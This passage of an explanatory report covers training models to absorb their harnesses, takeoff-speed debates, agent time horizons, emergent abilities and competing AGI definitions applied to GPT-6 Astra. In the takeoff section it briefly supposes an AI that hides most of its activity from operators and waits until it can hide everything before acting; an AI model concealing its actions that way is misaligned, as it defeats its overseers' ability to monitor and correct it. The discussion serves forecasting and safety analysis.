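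3. A frozen copy of the original model reads the plan and goes through the unaided answer, giving its own probabilities for each next token.
4. Training moves the model's probabilities towards those of the copy, although the model being trained does not see the plan when it answers.

Zhao and co-authors used a different harness both to choose the criminal charge in a legal case and to classify chemical reactions. The harness retrieves similar past examples, drafts an answer, then retrieves examples for and against the draft before deciding.

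| | Criminal charges (F1, a measure of accuracy) | Reaction types (% correct) | Mathematics (% solved in at least one of eight attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model alone | 55.3 | 30.1 | |
| Original model in the harness | 60.2 | 79.0 | |
| Reinforcement learning, no harness | 62.4 | 90.0 | 66.6 |
| Training on reference answers, no harness | 64.3 | 88.0 | 66.7 |
| Trained with the harness, tested alone | 69.5 | 90.8 | 69.5 |
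| Trained with the harness, tested in it | 68.4 | 83.6 | 69.1 |

After training, the harness no longer helped on any of the three tasks, and it made results worse on reaction types. But other kinds of training also produced much of the improvement. Reinforcement learning without a harness came within one point of training with the harness on reaction types and within three on mathematics. The five-point lead on criminal charges is the best evidence that the model learned something from the harness itself.

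In mathematics, it is unclear how much of the harness's original benefit the model absorbed. The harness had raised the untrained model's score from 25.6% to 43.5%, but those scores are for one attempt per problem. With eight independent attempts, a model with a 25% chance of solving a problem would solve it at least once about 90% of the time.

In the legal results, the model cited a similar past case in 39 of 40 sampled answers by the end of training, although it no longer had any cases to consult. Zhao and colleagues concluded that it had absorbed the form of the procedure into its weights, but not the contents of the case library. This is only partly useful in law, because a precedent cited from memory may not exist.

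The harness could also mislead the trained model. In one case, a man with heart disease died after a fight. Without the harness, the model named both intentional injury and the correct charge, negligent homicide. In the harness, where the five most similar cases all involved intentional injury, it dropped the correct charge.

### Why the two results are mostly compatible

The harnesses that Zhao and colleagues trained a model to absorb make only two main calls per problem, and the trained model could write up to 8,192 tokens. Gai and colleagues would expect absorption to succeed with such a simple procedure and so much room to reason. Their theorem concerns long searches and very short reasoning, so neither paper refutes the other.

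They also agree that models can't absorb everything a harness does, though for different reasons. Zhao and colleagues exclude live web searches, code execution and other exchanges with the outside world from what a model can absorb. For example, a model might learn when to look up a share price, but it can't learn tomorrow's price in training.

It is still disputed why the same-size students failed. Gai and colleagues blame the students' limited capacity, but the training method may have contributed. In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on several kinds of work, including choosing which chemicals to combine to make a given product. On that task, the model's success rate was 12% at the start and still 12% after it was trained to copy complete runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. The researchers then had GPT-5.6 Sol correct the smaller model's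 own steps with as few changes as possible, using guidance from a specialised harness. Training on these corrected runs raised the success rate to 30% without making the model larger.

Much of that gain came from the guidance. The trained model scored only 11% when GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the steps without the guidance, and 15% when Sol had access to the correct answers. This suggests that the model learned more from guidance on procedure than from the answers.

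Training raised the average success rate without the specialised harnesses from 23.3% to 44.3% across chemistry, spreadsheets and work with simulated apps, compared with 41.7% for the untrained model with them. In chemistry, success was still higher with the specialised harness (38% versus 30%), because it supplied knowledge of reactions and a program that checked molecules. The trained model also kept a simple harness that ran its commands in a loop, so the result does not conflict with the theorem. Ye and colleagues say their method reduces what a harness has to provide but does not remove the need for one.

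### Training a model inside its harness

Some developers now train a model in the harness it will be deployed in, which makes it harder to tell whether models can absorb what their harnesses do. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on tasks meant to make it a better collaborator in the command-line version of Codex. OpenAI has not published its full training method, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out, so the details have to come from other groups.

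*LEGO-RL* (2026), from Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, reports training the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B inside three existing coding harnesses. The model's scores on software repair rose from 64.0% to 70.4% in OpenHands, from 62.4% to 68.2% in Claude Code, and from 57.2% to 66.6% in OpenCode.

These gains could come from general skill or from familiarity with one harness's tools. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) separates the two by moving a trained model to harnesses it has not used. Training in ZeroClaw raised the model's score by 13.5 points in ZeroClaw, but by only 3.3 in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex. Training in all three raised its Codex score by 20.3 points. Much of what the model learned was evidently how to work with a particular harness. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) found only small and statistically inconclusive gains in a harness not used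 in training. In *Harness-S* (November 2026), the trained model still outscored rival methods in Claude Code and OpenClaw, but it scored lower there than in its usual harness.

In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) repeatedly changed the harness while training a 9-billion-parameter model to repair software. A stronger model wrote advice on repair strategies, and another designed tools and automatic reminders. The benefit of the advice lasted after the researchers removed it, but removing the tools and reminders lowered performance by up to 7.7 percentage points.

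The advice worked best when it explained why a repair strategy applied but did not reveal the solution. Hints that included the code changes produced more successes during training but worse results afterwards, because the model had skipped finding the fault and deciding what to change.

In the same experiment, the job of testing repairs moved from the model to the harness. As training went on, the model ran fewer tests on its repairs, despite having a testing tool and getting reminders. The model that designed the tools responded by changing the tool that prepares a repair so that it ran the tests automatically.

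### Long reasoning as a loop

These experiments support the expectation that training will make many current harnesses unnecessary, since training has already moved advice, planning and habits of checking into model weights, at least in part. But they give only limited support to the single-learner view, because in each case researchers chose the procedure, built the training data and updated the weights, and the model stopped learning when they had finished. A model that has absorbed many harnesses this way is one very capable system, but it has not acquired a skill by itself in the sense Sutton and Javed require.

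The assembled view now has a precise example of a harness adding an ability that its model could not have in one short pass, although the example depends on an unproven conjecture. "Elicitation" is the wrong word for adding an ability. But the example supports loops in general, not only loops in a harness, because the extra power comes from repeated passes and stored results. A model also uses both when it reasons at length, since software runs the network once for each token and feeds the result back in. The growing text serves as memory, much like the list of points in the route search.

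If a reasoning model counts as a single system, then a system that needs a loop can also be one. Systems still differ in whether the weights or separate code control what to keep, what to try next and when to stop. Training has been moving some of that control into the weights. But a 1.4-million-token proof search does not fit in QED-Nano's context, and a model that works past its context limit still needs something outside the weights to store what it has found.

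Models may also never finish absorbing what their harnesses do. Ye and colleagues expect better models to build better harnesses, whose benefits then go back into the weights. Each harness would be temporary, but the most capable system at any given time might still be a model with a harness around it.

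## Whether capability arrives in steps or on a slope

Models may keep taking over what their harnesses do while developers, or the models themselves, build new harnesses. The capability of the combined system could then rise a little with every release, or stay limited for years until one release removed the last obstacle. People who disagree about this often accept the same test results but differ on whether to chart progress by test scores, the length of job an agent can finish, or effects on the world.

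### A slightly worse version comes first

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that AI capability will arrive gradually. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. Before anyone has an AI that could transform the world, someone will therefore have one that is nearly as good and is already transforming the world nearly as fast.

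He also proposed a test, under which a takeoff is "slow" if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now, so even a slow takeoff would mean growth about six times faster than today's. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous but very steep. The post reports Davidson's estimate that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

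Human evolution looks like a counterexample to gradual progress, because chimpanzees have brains much like ours but far less than a tenth of our technology. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness. Engineers do optimise AI for usefulness, so he expects its usefulness to improve steadily, even if other qualities jump.

### The last missing piece

In a long online exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage. He accepted that every breakthrough has precursors, but objected to the inference that a precursor with 95% of the technology should have at least 10% of the impact. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first aeroplane, for example, were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

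One of his reasons is that the world contains thresholds. AlphaFold and its successor AlphaFold 2 both predict the shapes of proteins, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other methods. Similarly, an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have reason to wait until it could hide everything before acting.

Capability could also arrive in steps because a small change in design can add many abilities at once. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping flint and outwitting other people, yet the same brains can build nuclear plants. Yudkowsky concludes that some designs generalise very widely and that AI developers could find one by chance. An AI that redesigns itself could cause a further jump in capability.

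Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects a "sharp left turn", the point at which an AI starts to work well in fields far from its training, such as physics and bioengineering, without specific practice in its most impressive feats. His argument does not depend on AI improving itself, since people outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. Aircraft, for example, sharply raised the record for how fast and how high any animal had travelled.

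The argument from evolution rests on one case, which is too few to show how often such jumps happen. Christiano's reply assumes that developers who aim for usefulness will find no sudden route to it. He would expect jumps in capabilities that nobody trained for directly, which might include the ability to generalise to unfamiliar fields.

### No milestone at all

In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a critical threshold. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapons. An explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the bombs affected the world at once. They expect AGI to bring neither such clear proof nor such immediate effects.

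Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a capable model's effects take time, because companies must turn it into products, train staff and reorganise their work, and governments must write rules. With electricity and computing, this took decades. Even during the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3% a year, and the period was remarkable for how long growth lasted. They also separate capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which depends on what people allow the system to do, so a more capable model does not automatically get access to laboratories or bank accounts.

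They allow for one exception. If AI could speed up AI research without limit, some effects might be discontinuous, although they still expect wider adoption to be slow. They want early warning systems for that case, and point out that AGI could exist without such a speedup.

Narayanan and Kapoor unexpectedly agree with Yudkowsky that regulation and reluctance will keep weaker AI from adding much to world output. Yudkowsky expects output to stay on trend until a system arrives that can get round these obstacles. Ordinary economic growth in 2026 is therefore consistent with both positions. It fits Christiano's position less well if very powerful AI is close. If such a system arrived within two or three years, there would be no time for world output to double over four years first, so his slow takeoff would not have happened even if every test score had risen smoothly.

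A gradual arrival can still require decisions. *AGI is not a milestone* argues that a company's announcement of AGI would give nobody a reason to act. *AGI is Here*, a forum post from February 2026, announced a "minimum viable" AGI but admitted that the announcement might have come with earlier models. A commenter replied with Ord's analogy of hikers climbing into a cloud, who cannot say exactly when they entered it but at some point need to rope themselves together.

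### Three pictures of the same progress

A steady improvement can look sudden if a task requires many steps in a row. Suppose an agent has to get 100 steps right, its errors are independent, and it cannot correct them. If it succeeds at each step with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*¹⁰⁰. Raising *p* from 99% to 99.9% therefore raises its chance of completing the task from 37% to 90%.

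In this hypothetical series of releases, each one halves the previous error rate:

| Reliability per step | Success on a 100-step task | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 0.02% | 8 steps |
| 96% | 2% | 17 steps |
| 98% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 99.75% | 78% | 277 steps |

All three columns describe the same improvement. In the first, progress appears to slow, with gains shrinking from 4 points to a quarter of a point. In the second, the agent is useless for two releases and then becomes competent over the next three. In the third, the agent's range doubles with each release.

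*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arithmetic to argue that short tests can make progress seem slower than it is. If users care most about how long a task a model can complete, small gains in reliability matter a great deal once reliability is high.

By the same arithmetic, a harness can turn gradual improvement into a sudden jump. If an agent makes errors on 1% of steps and a checker catches and repairs nine in ten, the remaining error rate is 0.1%. Success on the 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%, with no change in the model. Raising the share of errors caught from 90% to 99% would make the tasks the agent can complete half the time another ten times longer. An agent that learned to catch nearly all its own mistakes could therefore go from hour-long jobs to month-long ones quite suddenly.

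### When one mistake leads to another

Errors are not independent in practice. To see how, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. The model gets a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number. At each turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

Nearly all the models completed the first step almost perfectly. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier replies to include a chosen share of wrong answers. The higher that share, the more errors the models made at turn 100, and this was also true of larger models. Even when the earlier replies contained no errors, accuracy was lower than at the start, so the length of the context also caused some of the decline.

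Reasoning models did not become less accurate after seeing their own errors, and they could carry out far more steps in one turn. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps, while its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100. GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. The difference between V3 and R1 is a real jump from one change in training, and the table above would not predict it. But part of the jump comes from making V3 do the arithmetic without writing out its working.

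### Agents with a half-life

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an agent completes half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simple explanation for why success falls as tasks get longer. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work, its time horizon *T* is a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance, and its chance of finishing a task of length *t* is

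*S*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*T*).

Doubling a task's length squares an agent's chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. By the same formula, an agent is 80% reliable on tasks about a third as long as its 50% horizon, 99% reliable on tasks about a seventieth as long, and 99.9% reliable on tasks about a seven-hundredth as long.

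There were early signs that this was too simple. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, where a constant failure rate predicts about three times. People also held up better on long tasks than the model implies. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate would leave them only a 0.4% chance at 12 hours. Their actual success rate was above 20%. (Ord's essay gives the prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, which is the figure for six.)

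Hamilton (2026) fitted a curve with an extra number, *k*, that lets the failure rate change during a task:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*),

where *s* sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that his earlier model was probably wrong.

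The correction greatly shortens the tasks an agent can complete reliably. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, a constant failure rate implies 99% reliability on tasks of almost 9 minutes. With *k* at 0.6, that task length drops to about 31 seconds. Another curve that fits the data slightly better gives 99% horizons about 20 times longer than Hamilton's, and Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain".

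But the data may not show that failure rates fall during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of eight hours. Agents would complete 71% of one-hour tasks, 55% of two-hour tasks, 38% of four-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks. Failure seems to become less likely with time, even though the rate is constant within each task, because the agents' successes on long tasks are mostly on the easy kind.

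Running each task twice can distinguish between these explanations. With a constant failure rate, the chance that two one-hour runs both succeed equals the chance that one two-hour run succeeds, which is 55% in the example. If failure becomes more likely as a task goes on, the chance is higher for the two one-hour runs.

Ruiqi Zhao applied this idea to METR's published results and found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate for any model. In the older of two data releases, comparisons between separate batches of runs suggested a rising rate for the five strongest models. The result was weaker in the newer release and disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that real people had been timed on. The method also assumes that long and short tasks have the same mix of difficulty, which METR's data cannot confirm. A rising rate might mean that mistakes build up, as they did for Sinha and colleagues'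 models without reasoning, or that difficulty grows faster than the time people need.

This matters to the argument about steps because employers require different levels of reliability. Under Ord's original model and a seven-month doubling time, agents reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about four years after they reach 50%. If horizons double every four months, the delay is about two years. Work that tolerates errors would therefore change long before work that doesn't, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that agents will become useful enough for different jobs at very different times.

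### Abilities that appear in training

An earlier dispute concerned jumps between models of different sizes. In 2022, Jason Wei and co-authors described "emergent abilities", which were missing in small language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and co-authors replied that many of these apparent jumps were caused by strict scoring. If a five-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, a model scores 3% when it gets each digit right half the time and 77% when it gets each digit right 95% of the time. With partial credit, most of the jumps became gradual improvements, though a few remained.

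Later experiments partly supported both sides. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models of several sizes, with many copies at each size that differed only in their random starting weights. For addition, they trained 200 copies at each size and tested them on longer sums than those used in training. At many sizes, some copies solved the longer sums while others mostly failed, forming two distinct groups. The groups remained when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure of error, so strict scoring had not created them.

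The probability of success changed gradually. Suppose 20% of training runs learn a skill at one model size, 50% at the next and 80% at the third. A developer who trains a single model at each size might see two failures and then a success, and report a breakthrough at the third size. Another might report one at the second. An average over 200 runs would show only a steady rise.

There was also a real threshold in the number of layers. Single-layer models never handled the longer sums, however wide they were, and successful runs appeared abruptly once the models had three layers. But this minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

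The experiment on full language models is less impressive. Training them repeatedly from scratch would have cost too much, so Zhao, Qin and colleagues reset the last attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. The results again formed two groups, but the jump between them was largely in learning to answer with A, B, C or D. One group mostly failed to use that format, and many models in the other scored little better than guessing.

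In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined when abilities appear during training. They studied ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of small models with copies saved throughout training. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The ability appeared suddenly, at a different point in each run, and some of the smaller models never acquired it. Larger models acquired it earlier on average.

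Baherwani and colleagues traced the change to attention patterns, which determine how much the network draws on each earlier token. They copied the patterns from the first saved model that could do a task into the one saved just before it, which could not. This often recovered most of the missing performance. In a separate artificial task, where the correct pattern was known, giving the network a strong hint about the pattern made learning smooth and almost immediate.

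These models are tiny by current standards, and continuing a sequence is a narrow skill. If general ability consists of thousands of such skills, each acquired at its own random moment, the total will rise smoothly. Yudkowsky's position instead requires a single discovery that unlocks many skills together. These experiments don't rule that out, but they showed separate patterns for separate tasks.

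### One model, on trend and off the chart

The main measurements of recent progress fit this account. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and Epoch published the values below in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). The time horizons come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). The ARC-AGI-3 scores all come from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives models less help than the one used for Astra's 99.9% score.

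| Measure | Early | Middle | Latest in the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 125.8 (GPT-4, March 2023) | 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| METR 50% time horizon | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4) | 214 minutes (GPT-5) | at least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026) |
| Best ARC-AGI-3 score | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

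Scores on Epoch's index rose about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra, close to the recent trend of 14 or 15 that Epoch reports. In 2024 the best score started to rise about 90% faster than before, but the rise was still gradual, and nothing in the later figures looks like a jump.

METR's measure cannot show whether capability in the newest models rose in a step or on a slope. Horizons doubled about every seven months up to 2025 and about every four months in later measurements. But METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are long. For a model released since the spring, METR could not reliably distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 200.

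A broad index can rise steadily even if every test in it jumps. If an index has 20 tests of increasing difficulty, and models go from 0 to 100% on one of them each month, the average rises by 5 points a month. Test designers add to the effect because they usually build a new benchmark to be just beyond current models and replace it once models have solved it. ARC-AGI-3 started near zero for this reason.

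This is why Astra can fit Epoch's trend and still be what ARC Prize calls a "step-function change". ARC Prize noticed a "binary-like pattern" in the games, where scores stay low until a model infers the rules. Models can therefore go from failing to solving many games with similar demands within a few months.

Even this step may be a slope if the score is expressed as odds, meaning the points a model won divided by the points it missed. The odds rose about 86-fold in the four months from March to July and almost fourfold in the six weeks to September, which is roughly a tripling every month in both periods. Three results from two companies are too few to establish a trend, and ARC Prize changed its human baseline slightly after March. Still, the apparent leap to Astra was no faster on this scale than earlier progress, most of which happened when scores were too low to attract attention.

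### What would favour each position

A jump on one test is weak evidence about general ability. Yudkowsky and Soares's view would have stronger support if a single release gained about 15 points on a broad index, a year's worth of progress, and also improved greatly on unrelated tasks that its developers had not trained it for. The support would be stronger still if earlier models with nearly the same design had shown only a small part of the improvement.

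Christiano predicts large economic effects before the most powerful systems exist. A four-year doubling of world output would be decisive evidence for his view, but growth should rise well above its usual range long before that, while the best AI still has obvious gaps. If growth stayed normal until a system could do practically everything people do, and then rose explosively, he would be wrong about the order.

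Narayanan and Kapoor's view would gain support if most researchers agreed that a system had passed a demanding threshold and employment and output then changed slowly, over decades and at different times in different industries. Mass replacement of workers across many sectors within two or three years of one release would count heavily against their view. A sharp speedup in AI research once AI systems ran it would also count heavily against it, although they have already conceded that this might cause some discontinuities.

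The evidence so far favours a gradual rise in broad capability, with many small steps within it. This counts less against Soares than it might seem, because he expects little warning before a sharp left turn. He admits that people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late, which he calls inconvenient. But he also says he might change his mind if AI passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn. Astra learned the rules of games it had never seen, and its score on Epoch's index stayed on trend. That is modest evidence of the kind he asks for, though the games are played on grids of coloured cells and are much simpler than bioengineering.

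## How definitions and forecasting questions decide the answer

Epoch's index can show whether Astra is on trend, but not whether it is an AGI, which depends on the definition. The definitions in use do not all measure the same thing. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applied five families of definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on levels of capability, psychological tests or learning efficiency did not, and the economic ones left it open for lack of evidence that AI had replaced workers. Because Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, the exercise illustrates how the definitions differ rather than measuring it.

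Three properties of a definition of AGI matter most to the dispute between the assembled and single-learner views: whether the system may use tools, whether it must be one system, and whether AGI is a threshold or a position on a scale.

### From a formula to comparisons with people

Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg popularised the term "AGI" in 2002, according to Jasmine Sun's essay *agi (disambiguation)*. Goertzel's early description suits the single-learner view because it included some self-understanding and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was built. A few years later, Legg and Marcus Hutter dropped requirements about how a system thinks and defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

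They also wrote this as a formula. The intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ),

where μ runs over all the environments that a computer could simulate, *V* is the agent's expected success in an environment on a scale from 0 to 1, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simple environments therefore count far more than complicated ones. An environment of 10 bits has 1,024 times the weight of one of 20 bits, so an agent that fails completely in the first would need perfect results in 1,024 of the second kind to make up for it.

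An agent here is anything that receives observations and returns actions, including a model with a harness or a network of agents that acts through a single channel. The formula scores agents on a scale with no threshold for AGI. As with Chollet's measure, nobody can calculate the score exactly, and program lengths also depend on which reference machine runs the programs. Legg later said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that people are the natural reference machine, and *agi (disambiguation)* gives this as his reason for moving to comparisons with human performance.

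ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This definition applies Chollet's idea of skill-acquisition efficiency and adds a threshold at human level. ARC Prize does not exclude tools, but it believes a future AGI should be able to solve its games in the minimal Standard harness.

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (Meredith Ringel Morris et al., first published in 2023) replaced the single threshold with several. It rates a system against skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th. Morris and co-authors placed the language models of the time at the lowest level, "Emerging", and considered "Competent AGI" the closest match to what most people had meant by AGI. The levels are based on what a system can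 do, not how it does it, so a system could presumably reach one by using tools.

Morris and Legg also co-wrote a later Google DeepMind framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026). It divides general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties and proposes testing each with tasks that developers have not seen. The result is a "cognitive profile" of a system's strengths and weaknesses rather than a verdict on whether it is AGI.

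OpenAI's charter, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The plural "systems" leaves room for several systems working together, and the wording doesn't exclude tools. But "most" and "outperform" set a threshold, and whether AI has crossed it could depend on whether the value of work is measured by hours, wages or jobs.

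### Ten abilities and the missing memory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" match or exceed those of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of statistical work on human ability tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

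| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues gave the abilities equal weight because they did not want to assume which ones matter most in a machine. In people, skill at reasoning about unfamiliar problems predicts performance on many other tasks, but this may not be true of AI.

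In their tests for memory storage, the AI must answer in a new session, with external tools switched off. In one test, a tester introduces the AI to several fictional people and asks about them after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. In another, the AI learns a procedure for cleaning up a certain type of data and has to apply it a week later.

This rule is needed because of what Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a system may use a long context in place of long-term memory. It may also use a search tool, which can supply facts that the model cannot reliably recall but hides the fact that the model has no lasting memory of its own experience. Both contortions can create "a brittle illusion of general capability" and lead people to misjudge when AGI will arrive.

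An advocate of the assembled view can object that the rule is circular. A system that does everything an educated adult can do, but keeps its memories in files, would score at most 90. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a proper memory might be a module that continually adjusts the model's weights, such as a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights that developers train separately). A system that stored its memories as weights in a file would then pass, while one that stored them as notes would fail, even if both gave the same answers after 48 hours. The distinction is easier to defend for skills that are hard to write down, such as playing the saxophone, Patel's example, than for the names of fictional people.

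How the scores are combined also matters. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile of scores with the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so one missing ability brings the result close to zero. GPT-5 scored 100%, 0%, 25% and 50% on the four parts of working memory. The ordinary average of these scores is 44%, but the paper's geometric mean is 1.9%.

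The choice of average can make a small improvement look like a sudden breakthrough. Suppose a model scores 100% on nine of ten abilities, and its score on the tenth, memory storage, rises from 0% to 1%. Its arithmetic mean rises from 90% to 90.1%, while its geometric mean jumps from 0% to 63%.

### GPT-6 Astra under each definition

People normally use Astra with tools. At launch, OpenAI introduced an experimental Codex feature that lets Astra keep notes when its context window fills and search earlier windows for anything the notes left out. OpenAI planned to make this the default within weeks. The table below applies each definition to Astra with tools and this feature.

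| Definition | Do tools count? | Must it be one system? | Threshold or scale? | Is Astra with its usual tools an AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Yes, as part of the agent | Only in having one stream of actions | Scale | No answer, since there is no cut-off and nobody can compute the score |
| ARC Prize | Allowed, but an AGI should manage with few | Yes, though it may have parts | Threshold at human level | Not shown: human efficiency in one family of games, no evidence for "any skill" |
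| *Levels of AGI* | Apparently | No particular design required | Scale with named levels | Unknown: no comparison with skilled adults across a wide range of tasks |
| Burnell and colleagues | The ten faculties do not settle it | The profile describes one system | Profile | No verdict intended, and no published profile |
| OpenAI's charter | Yes | No | Threshold | Unproven: some evidence on office tasks, none on most paid work |
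| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not in the memory tests | Yes | Scale with AGI at 100 | Probably not, but no published score |

The results on practical work are the most relevant to the charter. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (which tests operating a computer), 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, and 41.4% on AutomationBench (which tests whole workflows). Most of the comparisons are with other models, so they don't show whether Astra outperforms the people who do this work. According to TNW, Astra did worse than Sol on a set of economically weighted tasks run by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, but better on long knowledge work.

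OpenAI's figures also changed on the day of the launch. TNW reports that Fortune compared saved copies of the announcement and found changes to five results. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points between runs and set-ups. Variation of that size could easily decide whether a system passes a fixed cut-off on one test, but it would not change whether a claim about most economically valuable work holds.

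The website for Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-ability definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, so any judgement of Astra under that definition is an estimate. Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 suggests that it would gain the single point for adapting to unstated rules, which GPT-5 missed. It would probably lose some of the four other points that depend on not inventing facts, since its hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's knowledge test was still 51%, down from 92% for Sol.

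Astra's total could change by up to 10 points depending on how the tester treats its notes. With its notes switched off and its weights fixed, Astra could not answer questions about an earlier session and would presumably score zero for memory storage. With its notes available, it might pass many of the same tests, provided the harness carried the notes into a new session. A later model with full marks for everything else would therefore count as an AGI or not depending on whether the tester treats its notes as memory or as a tool.

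### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the claim that Astra was an AGI at a press briefing on 3 September, but OpenAI did not formally claim it. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. "I think it might be about this model," he told reporters. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, quotes a firmer remark, "I think we're there."

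The reports disagree about which definition Huang had in mind. Constantin gives OpenAI's definition as systems that are "generally smarter than humans", and The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) attributes that wording to OpenAI's charter. OpenAI has used the phrase elsewhere, but the charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, which is a different test. A system could be smarter than most people by many measures and still be unable to take over most jobs because it is unreliable, lacks permission or can't do physical work.

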